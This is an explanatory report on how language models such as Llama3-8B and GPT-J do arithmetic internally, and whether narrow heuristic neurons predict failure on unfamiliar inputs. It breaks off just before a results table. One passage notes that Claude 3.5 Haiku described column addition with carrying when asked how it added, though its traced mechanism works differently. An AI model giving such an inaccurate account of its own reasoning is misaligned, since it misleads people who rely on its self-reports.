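# Do heuristic mechanisms in language models predict failure outside the training distribution?

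## Why would a model built from narrow rules fail on unfamiliar inputs?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how these networks reach their answers by measuring and altering what happens inside them. They have found that some models that add and subtract correctly do so by summing the effects of many narrow rules, each of which covers only some problems. These models do not seem to use anything like the column method that children learn at school.

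The argument that a model built from narrow rules must fail on inputs unlike its training data, such as longer numbers, new digit combinations or reworded questions, has several steps, and some are weaker than others.

### From prompt to next token

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 − 68 =" as its running example. Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, has a single token for each whole number up to about 1,000, so the prompt becomes four tokens.

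The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from one position in the prompt to another. In the example, a few heads carry information about 226, the minus sign and 68 to the position of the equals sign, where the answer has to come out. The second part is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, which is high when the incoming vector matches some pattern. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector. The MLP multiplies every output vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results:

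MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. For the model to answer 158, the token "158" must have the highest logit. Because the MLP output is a sum, many neurons can each raise that logit a little, and no single neuron has to raise it enough on its own.

### Heuristics and algorithms

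A heuristic here is a narrow rule inside a network that responds to one input pattern and makes the answers that fit it more likely. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that activates on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

That rule alone leaves 31 candidates. A second rule might favour answers ending in 8 when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third might favour answers between 140 and 160, which leaves only 158, although no rule computes the exact difference. Many heuristics whose contributions add up to an answer in this way form a heuristic ensemble, also called a "bag of heuristics" in the literature.

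A general algorithm is one procedure that gives the right answer for every valid input. Column subtraction is an example. To compute 226 − 68, we start with the ones column. Because 6 is less than 8, we borrow from the tens column and get 16 − 8 = 8. That leaves 1 in the tens column, which is less than 6, so we borrow from the hundreds column and get 11 − 6 = 5. That leaves 1 in the hundreds column, so the answer is 158. The same steps work on numbers with forty digits.

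On three-digit numbers an ensemble and an algorithm can give exactly the same answers, so the outputs will not tell them apart. Hence the interest in opening the model up. What researchers look for is a circuit, the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task. Their main tool is activation patching, which means copying a component's activity from one run into another to measure its causal effect. They run the model on a different prompt, say "21 + 17 =", and store the activity of each component. Then they run "226 − 68 =" and overwrite one component with its stored activity. If the probability of 158 falls, or the probability of 38 rises, the component matters. Nikankin and colleagues average the two relative changes, with P for probabilities before the patch and P* for probabilities after it:

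effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

Ablation is blunter. Researchers switch a component off, or replace its activity with an average over many prompts, and see what breaks.

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour a candidate circuit reproduces by itself. To calculate it, Nikankin and colleagues keep the circuit intact, replace everything else with averages, and record the logit of the correct answer as a fraction of the highest logit. They then place that fraction on a scale from 0 (every component averaged out) to 1 (the intact model). If the fraction is 1.0 for the intact model, 0.2 with everything averaged out and 0.92 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is (0.92 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.9.

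A faithfulness score describes only the prompts used to measure it. Here, the researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly and in which each operand and the answer fit into a single token. This is a sensible way to find the mechanism behind correct answers, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same circuit for six-digit problems.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same range and kind of inputs as the training data. It is out-of-distribution, or OOD, if it differs from that data in some stated respect. The kind of difference matters because a model may handle one kind but not another. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which proposes tests for how neural networks combine parts into wholes, distinguishes three kinds that recur throughout this report.

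The input may be longer than anything in training, such as an eight-digit sum for a model trained only on six-digit sums. Staying accurate on longer inputs is called length generalization, or productivity in linguistics.

An input may also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar parts in a new way. The ability to handle such inputs is usually called systematicity, and the standard example is that anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". The 2019 test uses a strict definition of a new combination, in which the model has to handle two words together after seeing them only in separate contexts during training.

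Someone may also reword a question, as in "What is 226 take away 68?". Substitutivity is the principle that the answer should stay the same if the meaning does. *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (2024) uses the same three tests.

None of these changes alters the rule of the task. A model is brittle if it is accurate in-distribution but sharply worse after such a change. A brittle model can still score well on an official test. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a network that was labelled "perfectly systematic", but *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports that this network interprets some strings correctly and gets minor modifications of them wrong.

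### The argument, step by step

Here is the inference from narrow rules to brittleness, with its steps pulled apart.

1. Training rewards any rule that gives the right answers on the training data.
2. Many different rules do that.
3. Training produces narrow rules in the regions where examples are dense.
4. Outside those regions no rule applies, or the wrong one does.
5. So accuracy falls on OOD inputs.

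Premise 1 is close to a description of how training works. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error on the examples it receives. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that to do well on average, a model must be approximately correct on the inputs that account for most of the probability. Mistakes on very rare inputs barely raise its average error.

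A toy case supports premise 2. Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new pictures of the same kind, so testing on those can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects around, accuracy dropped to the level of guessing because the network had learned to go by position.

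Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, make the point about addition itself, with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks what in her past use of "plus" makes 125 the right answer. Everything she has done so far fits another function equally well, which Kripke called quus:

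x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus all along, she should have said 5. Barman and colleagues apply this argument to models, with a model's training data in place of her past additions. The data are finite, so they are consistent with plus, quus and infinitely many other functions.

This establishes premise 2 but does little to support the rest of the argument. Kripke's puzzle is about justification, meaning what fact makes one continuation correct, not which one a learner will produce. People face the same puzzle and still answer 125. A network that ran a flawless column-addition procedure would face it too, since its training data would also be finite. Even if the data allow quus, we need a reason to expect training to select the wrong candidate before we can conclude that the model will do something like quus.

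Models might still learn plus, the ordinary addition rule, if their inductive biases (leanings towards some rules over others) favour it. Barman and colleagues do not deny that such biases help. They tried several ways of adding helpful structure to models and report that these extended the range of correct addition without removing the collapse on longer numbers. They object that the model then relies on the added structure for what the data could not supply.

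A preference for simple rules, the bias people most often have in mind, would keep a learner from choosing a clumsy rule like quus. But the serious rivals of a general algorithm are not clumsy. Position, for example, is a simpler cue than shape. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a preference for simplicity does not separate the intended mechanism from a shorter rule that merely fits the training data. When the shortcut is simpler, the preference may even favor it over the intended rule.

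Premise 3 is an empirical claim that holds only under some conditions. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to continue abstract patterns. The network saw one example of the form ABA or ABB, made of arbitrary tokens, and had to complete a second example by the same rule. In one version of the training data, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could succeed by learning each token's role without learning the pattern. Accuracy on familiar inputs was near the maximum. When Li and Webb tested the networks with the roles reversed, those with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules to learn failed, while those with larger vocabularies performed well.

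They also altered a network's internal representation of a role and checked whether its answer switched to the one that the opposite rule would give. With 100 tokens and two rules, the answer switched in 5% of cases; with ten rules, it switched in 95%. So the same kind of network learned either a shortcut or something much closer to the rule, depending on how varied its data were.

It is hard to say how much this helps a large language model. Its training text is much more varied than a toy vocabulary, which ought to weaken premise 3. But text that is varied overall can still include few examples of some kinds of input, presumably including sums with thirty digits. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

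Premise 4 describes two different failures. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, an image network may learn to detect grass. That rule would not respond to a cow on a beach, and it would respond wrongly to a green hillside with no animals. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that labelled such a landscape a herd of grazing sheep. In arithmetic, the first failure would leave no answer with a strong logit, and the second would produce a confident wrong number.

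If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows, and some cases fit the argument well. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* describes a model that gave driving directions in New York with near-perfect accuracy. When researchers closed some streets and added detours, its performance dropped sharply. The map implicit in its directions contained many streets that do not exist. However, one case cannot show that every collection of partial rules fails this way.

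### A strong claim and a weak one

People draw two different conclusions from this. The strong claim is that a model that computes its answers with an ensemble of heuristics will fail outside the training distribution. The weak claim is that we can predict where a model will fail if we know its heuristics.

The strong and weak claims could each be true without the other. Suppose an ensemble handles long numbers well, except when a subtraction has to borrow across several zeros. The strong claim would be false of that model, but the weak claim would be supported if somebody had found the gap by inspecting the rules before running the test. Or suppose every ensemble fails on numbers just longer than the longest in training. The strong claim would be true for length, but nobody would need a list of the rules to predict the failure.

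The weak claim is older. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models which judge whether one sentence implies another were relying on shared words. In a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported that rule and only 261 contradicted it. They wrote sentence pairs for which this rule and two related ones give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor." Four models with good scores on the usual test mostly got under 10% of these pairs right, where guessing would give 50%. A year later, Geirhos and colleagues collected many such cases from vision and language and described them as shortcut learning.

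That prediction correctly identified where failure would occur but didn't specify how severe it would be. Among the pairs that target word overlap, BERT, the strongest of the four models, scored 39% on one sentence construction and 0% on another. McCoy and colleagues derived their heuristics from the training data and the models' designs, without needing to find the rules inside a trained network.

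*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers' accounts of a model's mechanism should predict when the model will generalize, when it will fail, and which interventions would change that. It warns that an explanation can look convincing on the data that produced it and still miss the real mechanism. This makes the weak claim a requirement for interpretability research. The requirement is fair, because an account that only redescribes answers we already have doesn't help us predict what the model will do with a new input.

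### Could enough rules cover the new cases?

The opposing view is that models do use heuristics but don't necessarily fail on unfamiliar inputs as a result. Individual rules may be partial, and some may even contradict each other, but a large model has room for an enormous number of them. Quanta Magazine applies the saying "quantity has a quality all its own" to these rules, suggesting that enough of them together can make up for their individual flaws.

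Narrow rules can work on unfamiliar inputs if each rule depends on a feature that the model saw often in training. For example, subtraction problems with operands from 0 to 999 have a million ordered pairs of operands, but only 100 pairs of last digits. A model trained on 10,000 of these problems, chosen at random, will have seen 1% of them, but about 100 examples of each last-digit pair. A rule about last digits learned from those examples also applies to the other 990,000 problems. If other rules narrow down the size of the answer in the same way, the rules together can give the right answer to problems that weren't in the training data. Where several rules support the right answer, the model can still get it right when one of them fails.

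This casts doubt on premise 4, which concerns inputs outside the regions where examples are dense, because it is unclear in what respect the examples must be dense. An input can lie outside the training data as a whole and still fall inside the region that each separate rule covers. In that case, the premise fails, and so does the strong claim.

Of the three kinds of OOD input, the reply works best for new combinations of familiar parts, because the rules respond to exactly those parts. It is weaker for longer numbers. A last-digit rule could carry over to a twelve-digit problem if the model can still pick out the last digit, but a rule for answers between 150 and 180 would not help there. For new wording, the reply depends on whether the earlier layers turn "take away" into the same internal signal as the minus sign before the rules apply.

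## What happens inside a language model when it does arithmetic?

Nikankin and colleagues claim that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, based on experiments on Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave none of the models extra training in arithmetic because they wanted to see what ordinary training on text produces. Other researchers have studied the same models, or close relatives, and described mechanisms that sound quite different, such as trigonometry or separate circuits for separate digits. So before asking what heuristics predict, we need to know whether these models use them, and in what sense.

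### Finding the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues patched one attention head or MLP at a time, using 100 prompts for each of four operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division). They then checked the resulting circuit on another 100 prompts per operation.

Very few attention heads in Llama3-8B matter for arithmetic. Three matter for every operation, of which one copies the first number, one the operator and one the second number. To check that these heads carry nothing else, the researchers stopped information from earlier tokens from reaching the positions the heads copy from, and the circuit worked as well as before. So the model has to combine 226 with 68 after the copying, at the equals sign.

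The MLPs perform most of the computation. The first MLP acts at the positions of the numbers in the prompt and encodes useful properties of them. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. The MLPs in the second half of the network act at the equals sign. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a model's internal activity, were tested at each layer of this 32-layer model. They could predict the answer only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

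The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. Multiplication needed 20 attention heads to reach 0.90, while six were enough for each of the other operations. Answers had to be a single token, which limited them to numbers below about 1,000 for the Llama models and about 520 for the other two.

The restriction to correct answers matters more for some models than for others. With both numbers at 300 or below, Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, so excluding its mistakes removes few problems. Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J gets 23% and 9%. For these two, an explanation of correct subtraction covers only a small share of their answers. Their division scores are higher, at 75% and 64%, but half of the division problems have the answer 0. The paper reports similar results in all four models, and I would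 put much more weight on those from the two Llama models.

### From layers to single neurons

Next the researchers ranked individual neurons in the later MLPs by the effect of patching each one. They kept the highest-ranked neurons and replaced the rest with averages. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total), or 3,200 across 16 layers, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for any one operation mattered only for that operation.

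To see what a neuron responds to, they drew its activation as a map, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. A neuron that prefers differences between 150 and 180, for example, appears as a diagonal band. Many of the maps had patterns that a person could name, and the researchers sorted them into types:

- A range neuron responds when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in some interval.
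- A modulo neuron responds to a particular remainder. One neuron in layer 29 prefers differences that are divisible by 8, and the tokens it promotes most include 192, 384 and 576.
- A pattern neuron responds to certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- An identical-operands neuron responds when the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, one such neuron promotes 0.

A fifth type covers division, where some neurons promote a handful of unrelated answers. Other neurons respond to a single operand, and their output vectors often carry information for later layers to use rather than promoting an answer directly.

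A program then matched neurons to rules. If a rule covered 5,000 of the possible prompts, for example, the program listed the 5,000 prompts on which a given neuron contributed most and compared them with the prompts the rule covered. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron counted as implementing the rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

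That 91% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers drew up the types by looking at neurons, and the program had many rules to try: intervals of several widths at many starting points, remainders for eleven different divisors, and patterns of digits in three places. A neuron with any regular preference has a good chance of matching one of them. A match also requires only 60% overlap, so a neuron can miss a large share of the prompts its rule should cover. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge the general worry that people tend to impose their own categories on a model instead of finding the model's own.

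### Working through 226 − 68

For 226 − 68, the range rule for 150 to 180 and a rule for answers ending in 8 together leave 158, 168 and 178. A rule about remainders can then single out 158. The researchers observed the range rule in Llama3-8B. The other two rules are illustrations of types on the list, and nobody has shown that the model uses them on this problem.

Under the remainder rule, dividing 226 by 3 leaves 1 and dividing 68 by 3 leaves 2. Subtracting the remainders gives −1, and adding 3 turns this into the equivalent remainder 2. Of the remaining candidates, 158 leaves 2, 168 leaves 0 and 178 leaves 1, so the answer is 158.

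A network does not cross out candidates, though. It adds up logits. Suppose each rule gives one point to every answer that fits it:

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 488 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The right answer, 158, wins by one point. If the range rule responds at half its usual strength, 158 still wins, with 2.5 points against 2 for 488. If the remainder rule doesn't respond at all, 158 ties with 168 and 178, and any small contribution from another neuron determines which answer wins.

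### Switching the rules off

Nikankin and colleagues tested the idea with two ablation experiments. In one, they switched off every neuron that matched a single rule, such as "the first number is even", and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it does not. On average, accuracy fell more on the covered prompts, where it dropped 29 percentage points from 95%, so the model still got about two thirds of them right.

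The paper gives two reasons why the model didn't fail on all of the prompts. Some neurons respond to only some of the prompts their rule covers, so removing them didn't affect the rest. Several unrelated rules also support the answer to each problem, as in the table above, so the others still contribute when one is removed.

The other experiment therefore tested each problem separately. For each correctly answered prompt, the researchers identified the rules that should apply, given the two numbers and the answer, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. Switching off the relevant neurons hurt performance far more in all four models, and the difference was larger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J.

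They repeated this experiment on copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers saved during training and published. The copies tested ranged from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000, the last. In every copy, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy on the chosen problems close to zero.

These copies also show that the rules in the finished model accumulate gradually. Neurons that survive to the end account for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution at each earlier stage. The researchers found no sign that the model starts with another method and later replaces it. This evidence comes from one of the two models that are bad at arithmetic, so I hesitate to assume that Llama3-8B learned the same way.

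The ablations are good evidence that these neurons cause the model's answers and that the labels pick out the right neurons. They are much weaker evidence that the neurons act as a loose collection rather than as parts of a more orderly mechanism. For rules that directly promote an answer, the sorting program scores a neuron partly by how much it raises the correct answer, so removing the neurons that push hardest towards 158 will tend to stop the model answering 158, however those neurons came to push that way.

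### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, think models add in a more orderly way. They first examined how a model represents a number before computing with it. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 additions of two integers from 0 to 99. Their prompts included a short instruction such as "Output ONLY a number", which they found helped considerably. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right.

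They found that the vector for a number a in GPT-J is close to a fixed mixture of nine quantities. One is a itself. The other eight come in pairs, one pair for each of four periods T:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives a position on a circle. On the circle with T = 10, positions repeat every ten numbers, so 36 and 46 sit at the same point. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Combining a circle with the straight-line quantity places the numbers along a helix.

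To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, patched in a representation of a different first number, and measured how far the logit of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 8.34 at the best layer with the model's own vector for the new number, and by 7.21 with a vector rebuilt from only the nine helix quantities. The rise was 6.13 with a standard statistical summary and 3.09 with a curve built from powers of the number. The effect vanished when they fitted the helix to numbers in scrambled order, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

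To add two numbers, the model turns each dial for the first number and then further for the second. This is called the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. For 36 + 59, turning the ten-position dial 6 steps and then 9 more makes 15, which is one full turn and 5 steps, so the answer ends in 5. Turning the hundred-position dial 36 steps and then 59 more leads to 95. The straight-line quantity distinguishes 95 from 195, which sit at the same point on all four dials.

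The large dial gives the answer, but the small dials help guard against noise. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the large dial, so a little noise can turn 95 into 94, whereas they are 36 degrees apart on the dial with ten positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried addition with the straight line alone. A line fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly, but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums under 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

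In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that into logits. In principle the middle step is easy, because of an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Here x and y are the angles of the two numbers on the same dial. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not find where the network carries out this calculation. They have good evidence that the network starts with helices for the two numbers and produces a helix for the sum, but it could compute the sum's helix in some other way. Earlier researchers had found another method that uses angles, called "Pizza", in small networks.

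The evidence also varies across models. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum explains less of the behaviour than it does in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method. The evidence for the Clock is therefore strongest in GPT-J and weakest in Llama3.1-8B, while the evidence for a bag of heuristics is strongest in the Llama models. It is quite possible that each account is correct for the models where its evidence is strongest.

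The wave-like representation seems to be common to many models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) compared eight models from three families and found that all of them mainly use the same 63 wave frequencies to encode numbers. It also reports that sharpening these waves inside a model can reduce its arithmetic errors. Probes trained on bare sums decoded numbers poorly from ordinary sentences, while probes trained on ordinary sentences worked in both settings. This is a reason for caution about research in this area, since most of the experiments described here use bare sums.

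### Separate digits and separate paths

Students learn to do arithmetic one digit at a time. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in four models, including Llama3-8B. Digit-by-digit processing would be surprising in Llama3-8B, because it receives 347 as a single token rather than as three separate digits.

They scored each neuron by how well its activation distinguishes one single-digit addition problem from another. The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all involve 7 + 1 in the units column, so a neuron that responds similarly to all three may belong to a units circuit. They then ran the model on 261 + 512 = 773 and copied the activations of the units neurons into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. If the units circuit is separate from the circuits for the other digits, the model should now answer 573, with the last digit from the first sum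 and the rest from the second.

In Llama3-8B, the swap gave exactly the expected mixture in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The figures for Llama3-70B were lower, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

However, these circuits are not fully separate. When the researchers swapped the units neurons in Llama3-8B, the probability of the original answer fell by about 79 percentage points. The expected mixture, in which only the units digit changes, gained 31 of these points, and an answer with the tens digit changed as well gained nearly 11. All possible mixtures of the two answers together gained only 49 points, so the other 30 or so must have gone to answers that are not mixtures of the two.

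Together, the circuits also contained an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The two percentages measure different things, since a neuron can be sensitive to a digit without being necessary for the arithmetic.

Baeumel and colleagues left carrying out of their main experiments but tested it in a follow-up. They copied the units-digit activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. If the units circuit handled its own carry, the answer would change from 578 to 582. Instead, the answer that gained most was 572, which has the new last digit but no carry. They conclude that some other part of the network probably handles carries, but they have not found it.

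They also tested Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. To begin its answer to 347 + 231, it only needs to produce a 5. For this first digit, they found a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that soon shrinks to very little, and no units circuit. They suggest that the tens circuit checks for a carry. This result supports Nikankin and colleagues' earlier caution that their analysis might give different results for models that split numbers into digits.

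Researchers have also traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary of that work, one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer and another produces its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway produces "a sum near 92". The second takes the last digits, 6 and 9, and looks up the last digit of their sum, 5. The answer is 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

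This account has no separate carry step. The rough pathway accounts for the carry if its estimate is close enough. If the estimate were 89, the model would answer 85 instead of 95, because 85 is closer, and would be off by ten. When asked how it got its answer, however, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, so we can't rely on a model's own explanation to establish what it does.

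A weakness of this account is that the researchers traced the pathways in a simplified stand-in that reproduces the model imperfectly, but they checked some of the steps by intervening in the real model.

### One mechanism or several?

These accounts broadly agree that attention heads bring the operands to the last position and later MLPs combine them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found the same division in GPT-NeoX-20B using a different method, which converts the model's internal state into a predicted word after every step. The correct answer to a larger sum emerged only around layers 35 to 40 of 44 and rose sharply in the last layer. GPT-2 XL, which cannot do these sums, showed no such division.

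They go further and describe the successful model as working in a "function-like" way, with one operand as the input to a function and the other undergoing the change. They base this on the finding that in 64% of cases only one of the two operands ever showed up as a top prediction after an attention step. This is weak evidence, because the other operand may take a form that their method cannot read. The same model got at most 12% of problems with three operands right, so it doesn't seem able to apply the function twice in a row.

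Beyond this outline, much of the disagreement comes from studying different parts of the model. The helix describes how a model stores numbers, heuristics describe what single neurons respond to, and digit circuits and pathways describe groups of neurons. These descriptions can overlap. For example, a neuron that responds when the answer ends in 8 also responds when the ten-position dial points to 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe GPT-J's most important neurons quite well as sums of waves with the four periods. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with these formulas recovered roughly 75% of the performance.

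Baeumel and colleagues similarly propose that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits. For example, a three-digit answer is between 900 and 999 exactly when its hundreds digit is 9. In a small exploratory check on Llama3-8B, they found a neuron for answers in that range in the hundreds circuit and a neuron for even answers in the units circuit.

I think this is right for many of the neurons, but it can't be right for all of them. The rule for answers between 150 and 180 depends on the hundreds and tens digits together. Divisibility by 8 depends on all three digits of a three-digit number, and it doesn't follow from dials with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, because none of them has a period of 8. In Haiku, too, some of the important units respond to sums that start with particular digits, and these units have no simple description as waves. The rules that don't fit may have little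 effect, but nobody seems to have checked by testing the accounts against one another on the same neurons of the same model.

### Is any of this an algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark say that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms, while Nikankin and colleagues say that models use neither robust algorithms nor memorization. Part of this apparent contradiction comes from how they use the word "algorithm".

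If a general algorithm must give the right answer for every valid input, the Clock as described isn't one, because it has no dial for the thousands. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, which is why they kept to two digits. Within its range, the Clock treats every pair of numbers the same way, which makes it much more systematic than a list of memorized sums, but the evidence for it doesn't cover larger numbers.

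Digit circuits look closer to the school method, but they lack its most useful feature, which is that a child learns 7 + 1 = 8 once and uses it in every column. In Llama3-8B, largely different neurons handle different columns, so the model may have had to learn the addition table separately for each one. If so, it would need another circuit for a fourth column.

The bag of heuristics is closer to an algorithm than its name suggests. In the example of 226 − 68, one rule gives the answer's last digit, another its remainder when divided by 3, and a third the range it falls in. Each combination of last digit and remainder occurs only once in any 30 consecutive numbers, so if a range rule can always narrow the answer to 30 consecutive numbers, the three rules together will identify it for any subtraction. Such a set of rules would be an exact procedure if each rule worked every time. It falls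 short of an algorithm when the rules have gaps, such as an interval that no neuron covers or a neuron for even numbers that doesn't activate for 226. Nikankin and colleagues find neurons with gaps of this kind, and they trace the model's wrong answers to weak support for the correct one.

This makes "heuristic" a less informative label than it seems. Every neuron responds to some pattern in its input, so a close look at almost any mechanism will turn up narrow rules. The rule "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5" counts as a heuristic on the definition used here, but it is also an entry in the addition table that children memorize to run the column method. To predict what a model will do with a new sum, we would need to know which inputs each rule covers and how reliably it responds to them. We can't learn that from a count of neurons that match a rule on 60% of prompts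 with operands up to 300.

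## Which digit combinations fail, and does the mechanism say so in advance?

Nikankin and colleagues took 50 arithmetic problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly and 50 that it answered wrongly, and counted the heuristic neurons whose partial rules covered each problem. On average, the problems with wrong answers had more of these neurons, so a shortage of applicable rules does not explain the model's errors.

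For each problem, they then added up the neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct answer. The total was only slightly higher for the problems the model got right than for those it got wrong.

It is hard to predict failures from this because support for the right answer matters only relative to support for the other candidates. When many rules cover a problem, many may also support wrong answers, which could explain the surplus of neurons. To find out, we would have to add up every neuron's contribution to every candidate, which is more or less the same as running the model.

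The test also provides no evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because all the operands and answers lay between 0 and 1,000, a range in which Llama3-8B has presumably seen many examples. An account of why models fail on unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't explain these failures.

### Looking one digit ahead

The order in which models write digits lets us predict failures much more precisely. Column addition starts at the right because carries move left, but a language model starts its answer at the left. If it writes one digit at a time, it has to choose the first digit before it has written any of the digits that the carry depends on.

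Take two sums that differ by one:

248 + 351 = 599
248 + 352 = 600

In both sums, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and the tens digits add up to 9, one short of a carry. In the first sum the units digits add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer starts with 5. In the second they add up to 10, which carries 1 into the tens column. The tens column then adds up to 10 and carries 1 into the hundreds column, so the answer starts with 6. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens columns cannot distinguish these sums.

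In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that a model looks one digit ahead for a carry and no further. They based this hypothesis on linear probes trained to read each digit of a three-digit answer from a model's internal state just before it wrote the first digit. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which write numbers digit by digit, the probes read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. They got the units digit right less than 24% of the time at every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing.

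The hypothesis says which sums should be hard. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column and c the carry that comes into that column from the right. The carry that the model needs is

(t + c) / 10, rounded down

With one digit of lookahead, the model has access to t but not c. When we add two numbers, c is 0 or 1. Whatever c is, there is no carry if t is 8 or less, and there is a carry if t is 10 or more. The answer depends on c only when t is 9, so in that case the model lacks the information to determine it.

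Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 (0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on), so the carry is uncertain in 10% of sums with random digits. A model that guesses at random in these cases will be wrong in half of them and get 95% of first digits right. Always guessing that there is no carry would raise this to 95.5%, because only 45 of the 100 pairs of units digits add up to 10 or more.

Baeumel and colleagues forecast 97.4% accuracy because two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and only one of them, 9, is uncertain. But those sums are not equally common. Ten of the 100 digit pairs add up to 9 and only one adds up to 18, so 95% is the better forecast.

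The carry is uncertain more often when more numbers are added. With four numbers, the carry out of the units column can be anything from 0 to 3. If the tens digits add up to 28, the hundreds column will receive either 2 or 3, depending on the units. The same uncertainty arises whenever the sum of the tens digits ends in 7, 8 or 9. In general, if m is the largest possible carry from the column to the right, then m of the ten possible last digits of a column's sum leave its own carry uncertain. For k numbers, m is 9k/10, rounded down. With random digits, every last digit is equally likely, so the carry is uncertain in 10% of sums of two numbers, 30% of sums of four and 90% of sums of ten. Guessing at random between the two possible carries would get 95%, 85% and 55% of first digits correct. The published forecasts are 97.4%, 87.8% and 55.5%.

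### How well the forecast fits

An early version of the paper tested three models on five kinds of sum, with 100 problems of each kind. The table shows the percentage of first digits each model got right.

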